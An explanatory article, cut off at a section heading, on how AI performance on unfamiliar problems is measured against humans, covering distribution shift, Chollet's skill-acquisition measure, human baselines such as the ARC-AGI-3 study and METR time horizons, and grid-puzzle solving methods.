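# How AI compares with humans at unfamiliar problems, and how capable machines could become

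## What it means for a problem to be unfamiliar

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have compared their programs with people since the field began. They have tested them against chess players, exam candidates and professionals, and on many such tasks the programs have matched or surpassed people. People's strongest claim to a lead has been in handling situations unlike any they have met before, such as a new kind of puzzle, a strange building or a question that no textbook covers. Psychologists use the term fluid intelligence for the ability to solve new problems without relying on knowledge or practised skill. Much of the disagreement about how capable machines could become stems from two open questions: how much fluid intelligence AI systems have, and whether they could surpass people in it as they have in chess.

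Both questions are vague unless we specify what makes a problem unfamiliar, and to whom. A Finnish crossword is baffling to most readers of English but routine for a Finn. Whether a problem is unfamiliar to a machine depends on the machine's training.

### Training and test-time reasoning

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its parameters, typically billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. The parameters start out random, and so do the predictions. In pretraining, developers run the program over a vast body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The model learns English grammar and the capital of Peru this way, without anyone programming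 them in, because both help it predict text. Developers usually then train this base model on examples of good answers and on problems that come with a verifier, an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. After that, the parameters normally stay the same, whatever a user types.

Test-time reasoning happens after training, when somebody asks a question. Before answering, the model writes a chain of intermediate steps, often a long one, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. The model's parameters do not change, but it uses far more computation to produce the answer, and it can combine pieces of knowledge in an order not found in any training document.

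*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of fluid intelligence, argues that base models can only recall patterns from their training data and interpolate between them, and that test-time reasoning gave language models their first fluid intelligence above zero. Its evidence is that base models still did poorly on the foundation's oldest puzzles in March 2026, while reasoning models had made rapid progress. This is good evidence about one family of puzzles but weaker support for such a general claim. The foundation adds that reasoning models work well only where the base model already covers the field and a verifier can give exact feedback, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. This may overstate the difference, since human experts also reason better inside their fields than outside them.

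### In and out of distribution

Statisticians describe a task by a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and its answer y. Let p(x, y) be the distribution that produced the training examples and q(x, y) the one that produces the test examples. If q = p, the test is in-distribution, so the individual examples may be new but they come from the same distribution as the training examples. If q differs from p, the test is out-of-distribution (OOD), and patterns that held in training may no longer hold. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) notes that the traditional test is in-distribution, because developers hold back part of their data and score the model on that part.

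The distribution splits into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is the rule that links an input to its answer. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the rule stays the same, so q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a system that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. In *concept shift*, the rule changes but the inputs stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of newspapers in different places, which may receive the same articles but count different ones as local news. Another variety is *label shift*, in which the mix of answers changes but each answer still goes with the same sort of input, as when an epidemic makes flu ten times as common without altering its symptoms.

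A change of rule can severely hurt a system's performance. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on these shifts, describes a hypothetical yes-or-no task in which every probability p becomes 1 − p. The inputs look the same, but the better a system learned the old task, the worse it will do at the new one.

Covariate shift can also make a system fail, though it looks milder, because the training data may fit more than one rule. Say a system is meant to learn to pick the largest number from a list, and every list in its training data happens to run from small to large: 1, 4, 7 with the answer 7, then 2, 5, 6 with the answer 6. It may learn "return the largest number", but it may just as well learn "return the last number", which is simpler because it requires no comparing. Both rules are correct on every sorted list, including any held back for testing, but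 on 3, 9, 4 the first returns 9 and the second returns 4. Adding more sorted lists to the training data would not have distinguished the two rules, but adding a single unsorted list could have. Nothing in the training data makes 4 the wrong answer; it is wrong because the designer wanted the largest number.

Real learners do fall into this. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports an experiment with learning machines on six tasks, among them reversing a string of symbols. Each task has a length, N*, such that inputs up to that length cover every situation the correct procedure will ever have to handle. The experimenters trained the machines on inputs of up to 3, 5, 10 or 20 symbols, three times each, for a total of 72 runs. All 72 fitted their training data, but none of the 21 that stopped short of N* carried over to longer inputs. Once training on reversal reached five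 symbols, machines could reverse a string of a million symbols without error. Training just past N* was not always enough. On one task with an N* of 5, one run in three still had a wrong rule after training on inputs of up to ten symbols. The paper calls such a rule "quus", after the philosopher Saul Kripke's invented operation that agrees with addition for small numbers and gives 5 for everything else. These machines are not language models, and the numbers do not transfer to them, but it is still true that a perfect fit to past cases leaves open which rule a system has learned.

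### Kinds of novelty

Test data from a different distribution than the training data can differ from them slightly or greatly. Some differences are superficial. For example, a system that has learned to sort numbers between 1 and 100 may be given lists of the same length with numbers in the thousands. *Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues, 2024) calls this case value generalization and studies it because the standard neural network behind language models did badly out of distribution when trained directly on such tasks. A person who can sort would hardly notice the change.

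A new combination of known parts is a deeper kind of unfamiliarity. For example, a system may have seen red circles and blue squares but never a red square. Linguists and AI researchers call success at such problems systematicity.

A problem can also be unfamiliar because it is longer or deeper than any in training. Length and depth are different, since a short logic puzzle may take a great deal of thought and a long row of the letter *a* takes none. Samiei and colleagues define a problem as out-of-distribution in complexity when its simplest solution takes more steps, or has a richer structure, than the solution of any training example. In their examples, a learner can memorise the Roman numerals I, V and X but has to assemble LXXXIX by rule, and can recall 3 × 4 but has to work out 47 × 89.

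The same paper argues that more training data alone can never fix this weakness, because somebody can always set a problem more complex than any in the data. That premise is true, but finite data can be enough if the learner's design favours the general rule. The string-reversing machines above were trained on strings of at most five symbols and handled strings of a million. Samiei and colleagues accept that design matters when they conclude that the remedy lies in inductive biases, a learner's built-in tendencies to favour some rules over others.

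When the rule itself is new, because "local" now means something else or yes has become no, the training data cannot contain the answer. The system has to learn the rule on the spot, from an instruction, a few worked examples, or trial and error. Puzzle tests of fluid intelligence aim for this kind of novelty, since each puzzle has its own rule, illustrated by a handful of examples.

An unfamiliar problem can also lack a stated goal. In ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation puts the player in small game-like environments without instructions or a stated objective. The player has to find out both what the moves do and what counts as winning, and a player who guesses the goal wrong can fail despite reasoning flawlessly about the moves.

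### Why it is hard to know what a model has met before

With the sorted lists, anyone can inspect the training data and see that 3, 9, 4 lies outside it. Nobody can do this with confidence for a model trained on much of the web. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, give three reasons why unfamiliarity can't be measured robustly on ordinary language tasks. Outsiders are unsure what the training data contains. Even with the data, there is no agreed way to measure how far a given problem lies from it. And most problems can be broken down in many ways, some of which involve familiar pieces.

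That last difficulty is easy to underrate. Working out 47 × 89 by the school method takes four single-digit products and some adding. A shortcut is to treat 89 as 90 − 1, which gives 4,230 − 47, or 4,183. A model that gets the answer right may have used the school method, taken the shortcut, or recalled the product from a table on the web. The problem seems equally new in all three cases, judging only by the question.

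Secret test problems can still be familiar to a model if they are of the same type as the public practice problems. A developer can have a model invent more problems of that type, solve them, check the solutions with a verifier, train on the successful chains of reasoning, and repeat the cycle millions of times. The model then has never seen the secret problems but has trained on many like them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened, intentionally or not, with its first two sets of puzzles, which consist of coloured grids. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given the grids as bare integers, with no mention of colours or the test's name. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the test's colour code.

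So the model had seen the format before, which is unsurprising because puzzles in that format have been public since 2019. This weakens the assumption that a secret problem is an unfamiliar one, though it doesn't show that the model had seen anything close to the secret problems, or how much of its score came from familiarity with the format. The foundation concludes that test designers must make their secret problems out-of-distribution relative to anything they publish.

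One way around the difficulty is to create new problems. Koplow and colleagues randomly generate hidden formulas, each a chain of terms over zeros and ones so long that a copy is very unlikely to be in any training set. At each step, the model receives the terms found so far and a fresh batch of data. It must cancel the effect of the known terms and identify the next one, and the task is meant to leave no useful shortcut. As the chain grew, models working without code became drastically worse at finding the next term, and small models failed earlier than large ones. Models that could write and run code did not show the same steep decline. The formulas are almost certainly new, but they test depth of reasoning with logical operations that a model must already know to attempt the task.

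The alternative is to have people invent new problems by hand and check them for overlap. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation considered two environments probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This check compares environments only with one another, so it cannot detect whether one resembles something in a model's training data. To guard against that, the designers relied on avoiding similarity to existing games.

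### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

If nobody can be sure what a system has met before, a high score may reflect either an ability to handle new problems or a great deal of preparation. Chollet (2019), an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, proposed a definition of intelligence to address this ambiguity in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objected that AI researchers had been measuring skill, meaning performance at a given task such as chess, which developers can produce with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new ability a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with the greater skill.

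A situation can be new to a system but not to its developers. A program may handle a position well the first time it meets it because its programmers had foreseen positions of that sort. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation. Developer-aware generalisation is stricter, and requires that neither the system nor its developers have met the situation before. Without the stricter standard, ARC Prize says on its website, a score can measure the developer's cleverness in encoding knowledge rather than the system's own intelligence. Mass-producing practice puzzles is a modern version of the same problem, in which the developer's foresight enters through the training data instead of hand-written code.

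Chollet also grades systems by how much novelty they can take:

- No generalisation. A sorting routine that its author has proved correct for all inputs faces no uncertainty, so it has nothing to generalise to.
- Local generalisation. The system handles new examples from a known distribution, like a classifier that labels unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Ordinary in-distribution tests measure this.
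- Broad generalisation. The system copes with a wide category of tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee. Chollet's examples are a fully self-driving car and a robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered.
- Extreme generalisation. The system handles wholly new tasks that share only abstract features with anything before, across fields that nobody listed in advance. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were living things, humans above all.

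His formula turns the definition into a quantity. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the intelligence of a system is the average of this over a stated range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters and by how likely each course of training is. The range is part of the definition. Chollet measures intelligence relative to a scope of tasks, for practical purposes those that people can learn, unlike the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose earlier measure ranges over all computable environments.

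The terms need a notion of how much information a solution contains. Chollet takes it from Kolmogorov complexity, here written H(s), the length of the shortest program that produces a given string s. A million zeros have a low H, because "print a million zeros" is a short program. A million coin flips almost certainly have a high one, because there is no shorter way to give them than to list them. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s with t already in hand. With these:

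- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches on the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is H(solution | best training solution) ÷ H(solution), where the best training solution is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training data. It is the share of the real solution that remains to be found by somebody who has mastered the training data.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before any training on the task.
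- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. Data that repeat what it already has count for nothing.

In the sorted-list example, the shortest program that does perfectly in training is "return the last number". This is of little help in writing "return the largest", so the generalisation difficulty is close to 1. If the test lists had also been sorted, the training solution would have worked on them unchanged, and the difficulty would have been close to 0. The formula also divides by the sum of priors and experience. Two systems might both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task of difficulty 0.5 (the figures are invented), and an ordinary test would rank them equal. If one starts with priors of 0.1 and receives experience of 0.1, its value is 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2. If the other has priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.3, its value is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

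### A formula that nobody can compute

The main objection is that nobody can put real numbers into the formula. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes Kolmogorov complexity as the length of the ultimately compressed version of a file, and no program can calculate it for every file. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that no computable function stays within any fixed error of it either. If one did, subtracting the error would give a computable lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity that grew without limit. A short program could then search for a string whose bound exceeded a million and print it, even though that string supposedly requires a very long program.

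Gurevich's second argument concerns ratios. The value of H depends on the programming language used. Theorists usually disregard this because changing the language alters H by at most a constant, but the constant does not cancel in a fraction. Gurevich takes a task with a generalisation difficulty of 1/100 and moves to a language in which every program is a million symbols longer. The fraction becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost exactly 1, so a task that required little generalisation now seems to depend almost entirely on it. The language is contrived, and Gurevich grants that one could in principle choose a sensible language and keep to it. Still, the constant matters most when solutions are short, as they are for small puzzles.

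*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a rival measure that has the same problem as Chollet's, because it also relies on Kolmogorov complexity. The paper deals with this by proving how the measure grows for certain systems without calculating its value, but that would not be enough to rank two systems on a set of puzzles.

This makes the formula unusable as a tool but does much less damage to the idea behind it. Gurevich thinks that Chollet's approach does not really depend on the mathematics. He finds it hard to deny that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence, though he doubts that the whole broad notion reduces to it. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom he consulted, was less enthusiastic and asked what phenomenon in the world the definition is meant to capture.

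Test designers try to hold constant the factors they cannot measure. Chollet published his definition with a set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which is meant to require only core knowledge priors. These are basic ideas that people have from early life, such as objects, simple geometry, counting and goal-directed agents. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits experience. If all test-takers have roughly equal priors and experience, differences in skill can serve as a measure of differences in efficiency. Chollet concedes that quantifying priors is impractical and that ARC does not measure how much generalisation a puzzle requires.

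ARC-AGI-3 comes a little closer to the formula by measuring action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs to solve an environment on first contact, compared with people. The human players' moves provide a scale, which the formula could not. Because each move yields information, the number of moves is a rough and partial measure of experience. Under the ARC Prize Foundation's rules, a model's reasoning steps between moves and its calls to software tools don't count, so a system can use an enormous amount of computation on each move without lowering its score. The count also excludes what the model learned in pretraining.

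## Why human performance is the reference point, and what it measures

Many tests, including ARC-AGI-3, score machines against people, and developers regularly announce that a model has reached "human level" on an exam or a programming test. The phrase means little unless they specify which people they tested, on what tasks, and under what conditions.

### Why people are the yardstick

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the field's usual name for its goal, mostly means a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans the only existing example of general intelligence, which makes them the reference point for judging whether such a machine is possible, or close.

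Human performance is also a practical reference point. Jobs consist of tasks that people do to standards people can meet, so an employer considering giving a task to a machine wants to know how it compares with the staff. Human scores also make results on different tasks comparable. Suppose a model gets 60% on a law exam and 80% on a set of picture puzzles. The raw scores don't show which result is more impressive, but if 60% beats nine lawyers in ten and most adults get more than 80% on the puzzles, the law result is.

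Human results also help check the test itself. We learn nothing from a machine scoring zero on a puzzle if the puzzle is broken or hopelessly obscure, and the simplest way to rule that out is to watch a few people solve it.

### From Turing's game to percentiles

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) review this and eight later proposals in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They object that Turing's test often shows how easy people are to fool, and that language models have already passed some versions of it. They prefer to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by what a system can do, whether or not it thinks as people do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI this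 way, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher Shane Legg also does so, describing AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, but Morris and colleagues point out that his description leaves open which tasks and which people.

"Levels of AGI" rates AI systems by comparing their performance with that of people. A system is "Competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The lowest of these levels, "Emerging", is for systems that match or slightly exceed an unskilled person. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, to receive that rating. By this standard, the chess program Stockfish was superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT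 in September 2023 was an Emerging AGI, although it was already Competent at short essays and simple code.

The comparison group changes with the task. For writing in English, it includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the middle levels harder to reach than they look. If the list of tasks includes specialist work, a Competent AGI would have to match the median tax lawyer at tax law and the median translator at translation, which no single person does.

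Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare AI with one hypothetical person, a well-educated adult. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as that person's. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They adapted tests that psychologists use on people and gave each ability a weight of 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% in total, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

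| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |

Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern of scores across tasks is more interesting. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. This uneven profile, in which a system is far above people at some tasks and below them at others, is often called "jagged". The ARC Prize Foundation considers the word imprecise because, in its view, the strengths lie where developers have trained for the task.

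The total depends heavily on how one combines the ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets exceptional performance in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. It gets nine points for the two abilities, though it cannot retain anything between sessions. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero instead of 57%, because one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate the problem. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

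*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, describes the approach as only partly stable. Psychologists fixed the list of abilities, so the proposers can't revise it to suit a result, but they still choose how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and combine the scores.

In its paper on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence and concerns learning more than performance. That makes the human baseline harder to measure, because testers have to find people who have never seen the task and watch them learn it, rather than look up how well people do at it.

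### How testers build a baseline

A human baseline is how well a stated group of people performs on the same task as the machine. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers propose a way to build one (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Testers would recruit a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. Participants would receive the same instructions, worked examples and tools as the machine, and answer in the same format. The testers would then calculate what share of the sample the machine outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition.

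The education requirement is a compromise. The researchers want to cover the full range of human ability, but they also want to predict how systems will perform in real situations, which often require knowledge people gain at school. A different comparison group would change the result, because a model that beats most of the general public at chemistry may lose to most chemists.

The choice of statistic matters as much. A system that beats the median does at least as well as half the people in the sample. The best individual score is an unreliable threshold for "superhuman" performance because it depends on who took part, and Burnell and colleagues note that its uncertainty is hard to quantify. They use the 99th percentile as their top example instead, and add that even a representative sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human ability.

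Tools complicate the comparison most. A modern AI system often includes a search engine and a way to run code, and the same model can do better or worse depending on its harness, the software that gives it the task and tools and stores its notes. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, since that is what people will use, but they admit that this is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If the system can search the web during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. At a minimum, they require that the human participants get the same tools.

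In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of general-purpose AI models. They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably, even though developers often use such comparisons to claim superhuman performance.

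*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists what developers should report about human baselines, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the machine's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard, which covers more than baselines. The reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them.

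### What "humans score 100%" means on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's best-known claim is that humans can solve 100% of the environments in ARC-AGI-3. It documents its human study unusually well, so readers can check what the claim means. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, it contrasted the human result with that of frontier models (the most capable general models at the time), which scored below 1%, though later models have done far better.

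The testers ran 90-minute sessions several times a week at a centre in San Francisco. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, they recruited members of the public with varied ages, incomes, education and jobs, without controlling for any of these, and did not tell them that the games had anything to do with AI. Participants were paid about $130 for coming and $5 more for every environment they solved. They had one attempt at each environment, though they could restart the level they were on. They were asked to finish after 20 minutes and had to stop at 30. They got the same opening prompt and list of available actions as the models.

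The foundation reports 486 participants, 414 candidate environments and 2,893 attempts in its paper, but 458 participants on its website. About ten people tried each candidate environment. It was eligible for the test if at least two of them, playing independently, finished every level. Otherwise, it went back to its developer for changes. The final test has 135 environments.

So the 100% means only that the foundation included environments that at least two people could solve. It doesn't show whether any one person could solve them all. The foundation also published results for its 25 public environments, where people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players solved the environment labelled r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35 and two of 12 solved sp80. In 15 of the 25 environments, most players failed. The private environments, which the foundation uses for official scores,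 are harder for both people and AI, so the average success rate there is probably lower.

The 42% figure may understate human ability. On bp35, eight of the 12 players who failed finished at least six of its nine levels. The typical failed attempt lasted only about six minutes, which suggests that many people gave up long before the time limit. Players who wanted more $5 bonuses had a reason to abandon a hard game for an easier one, and the foundation excluded only the sessions with the most blatant cases of this. With more at stake, the remaining players might have persisted longer and solved more.

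The official scores use yet another human standard. The foundation ranks the people who completed each level by how few moves they made, and uses the middle one as the baseline (the third-placed player, if four or five finished). It originally used the second-best player, but found that one lucky run could set the baseline. A machine that scores 100% has therefore completed every level about as efficiently as the middle successful player, which is much better than the typical participant did, because the ranking excludes people who didn't finish.

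On ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous set of grid puzzles, the group also did better than its average member. The foundation tested the set on more than 400 people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable, but the average test-taker solved 60%. Two successes out of ten are good evidence that people can learn such games without training. To judge whether a model copes with new games better than an ordinary person does, it is fairer to compare the model with the average person's first attempt.

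The test is also limited because the foundation selected environments that people can solve. It can show where machines fall short of people, which is its stated purpose, but it excludes any problem that machines can solve and people cannot. Burnell and colleagues recommend including tasks at the limits of human ability for this reason, alongside tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines.

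### Large samples and doubtful tests

*Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people. The main test was the Divergent Association Task, in which test-takers name ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. A program scores the list by the average distance in meaning between the words, so "cat" and "dog" lower the score, while "cat" and "mortgage" raise it. The best models, including GPT-4, scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the participants had a higher average than any model.

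These two results are consistent. On a bell curve, the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile, so a model can comfortably beat the median and still fall below that average. GPT-4 falls between the two, having beaten about 72% of the participants. The study came out in January 2026, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the study cannot show what share of people current models would beat.

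Even GPT-4's percentile was not stable. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) gave it the same task, set to always choose its most probable next token, and found that it scored higher than 96% of people. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews the wider literature on such tests and finds that people do better in some experiments and machines in others, probably because the experiments use different methods.

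It is also unclear what a high score on this task shows about a machine. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) notes that the task mainly measures novelty, only one part of creativity, and compares models with a program that draws random words from a dictionary. The program has no creative ability, but the words it draws tend to be unrelated. In people, a good score may go along with other creative talents. But a test that psychologists have validated on people can fail to measure the same ability in a test-taker that has other ways of producing the answer, even with a sample of 100,000.

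### Measuring tasks by human time

Calculating a percentile requires many people to attempt the same task, which is expensive when the task takes a day. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, instead measures models against the time people take to complete tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks taking from seconds to many hours, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its estimated chance of success is 50%.

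If a model has a two-hour horizon, it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, and much office work has neither, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model could replace a worker for two hours.

The scale's great advantage is that it has no maximum, so in principle it can track progress from trivial tasks to month-long projects, but in practice there are too few long tasks. Timing people on work that lasts several days is expensive, few people finish, and METR has had to estimate the human time for some long tasks. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, its 50% point lies beyond the longest ones, and the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements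 above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

How long a task takes a person also depends on how familiar they are with it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors who were new to a piece of software took several times as long to fix its faults as the people who maintained it. The same repair can therefore count as a short task or a long one, depending on who is timed. A horizon based on newcomers' times is more relevant to unfamiliar problems, while an employer with experienced staff would want one based on maintainers' times.

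### Whether "human level" is a point on a line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no single scale of intelligence with insects near the bottom, people higher up and a future machine higher still. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and a system can be good with some and hopeless with others.

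To rank two systems overall, somebody has to divide this space into types of task and decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a Model X that does this and gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. The two ways of averaging GPT-5's scores, which give totals of 57% and zero, are a real example.

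Another objection to using people as the standard is that a list of "general" abilities drawn up by humans will tend to favour what humans are good at. Humans learn languages easily, but they have a tiny working memory and read slowly. The standard has also shifted. People considered mastery of chess a peak of human intellect until machines achieved it.

A common reply is that psychologists have found a general factor, *g*, in people, meaning that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without referring to this work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that a correlation within one species need not hold outside it. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but nobody concludes from this alone that they have everything that tends to accompany a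 high IQ in people.

Some evidence suggests that a common factor underlies the abilities of AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many of these abilities rise together as developers use more computation for pretraining. This supports ranking language models against one another, but it doesn't show where people would rank, since they didn't get their abilities from pretraining.

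Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few humans would make. If they are right, a single absurd mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. A single excellent score doesn't prove broad ability either.

Those who defend human performance as the reference point can accept much of this. Burnell and colleagues compare a system with people separately on each faculty and don't need an overall score. They concede that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that a list of human faculties leaves out abilities machines already have, such as sensing distance by laser. But they maintain that a system that lags behind people in any one faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence. Because that claim is about matching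 people, a list of human faculties is the right one to use.

Hendrycks and colleagues are less convinced that machine abilities are strange, and think much of the apparent disorder comes from workarounds. For example, a model without long-term memory can seem to remember an enormous text by rereading it. They warn that these workarounds can mislead people into thinking intelligence is too uneven to understand systematically. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and expect progress to come from repairing the few defective ones.

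Scoring each faculty separately does not entirely remove the problem of weights. "Reasoning" and "attention" each cover many tasks, and someone still has to decide how to combine the results. The objection applies least to narrow comparisons, such as that a model did better than 80% of a specific group at a specific task.

A machine that was better than people at every task on everyone's list would rank higher overall, however the tasks were weighted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His definition comes close to that condition, so it makes sense even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider a system that beats people at virtually everything much less likely than one with uneven abilities, because they expect machines to keep some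 weaknesses relative to people for as long as the two are built differently. That is a separate forecast, which does not follow from the absence of a single scale.

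## Solving a new kind of puzzle from a few examples

Chollet's grid puzzles provide the longest record of how machines perform on problems meant to be new to them. He published the original set, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, and ARC Prize added a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. In 2020 the best program solved about 20% of the secret puzzles in the original set. In July 2026, according to ARC Prize's table of verified scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Researchers disagree about how much of this rise comes from an ability to handle new problems and how much from practice on similar ones.

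### A small example

Each puzzle, or task, contains at least two pairs of coloured grids, and typically three. The same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The solver then receives a new input grid and has to produce an output that is correct in every cell. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, in ten colours.

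Here is an invented task on grids of three rows and three columns. In one pair, the input is black except for a blue cell in the top left corner, and in the output the whole left column is blue. In the other, the input has a single red cell in the centre, and in the output the cell below it is red as well. The new input has a green cell at the top right and a yellow one at the middle left. Testers usually give language models the grids as digits, here 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

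| | Input (rows from top to bottom) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 100 / 000 / 000 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Second example | 000 / 020 / 000 | 000 / 020 / 020 |
| New input | 003 / 400 / 000 | ? |

The first example fits both the rule "fill the column of any coloured cell" and the rule "extend any coloured cell down to the bottom edge". The second example rules out filling the column, because the cell above the red one stays black. Extending downwards gives 003 / 403 / 403 for the new input.

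The examples don't cover every case, such as two coloured cells sharing a column. Some real tasks have gaps like this, so the rules allow two attempts.

### Searching for a program

The earliest successful method was to search for a small program that carries out the rule. A search algorithm draws on a library of operations that people wrote in advance, such as "rotate the grid" or "extend coloured cells downwards". It tries single operations, then sequences of them, on the example inputs. When it finds a candidate that reproduces all the example outputs, it applies that candidate to the new input to produce its answer.

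The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, worked this way and solved about 20% of the private tasks. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the approach dominated for the next three years. Its weakness is that the number of candidates grows quickly with length. A library of 100 operations allows 100 million sequences of four operations and ten billion of five. The search will also fail if the library lacks an operation that the rule needs.

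### Training on the puzzle itself

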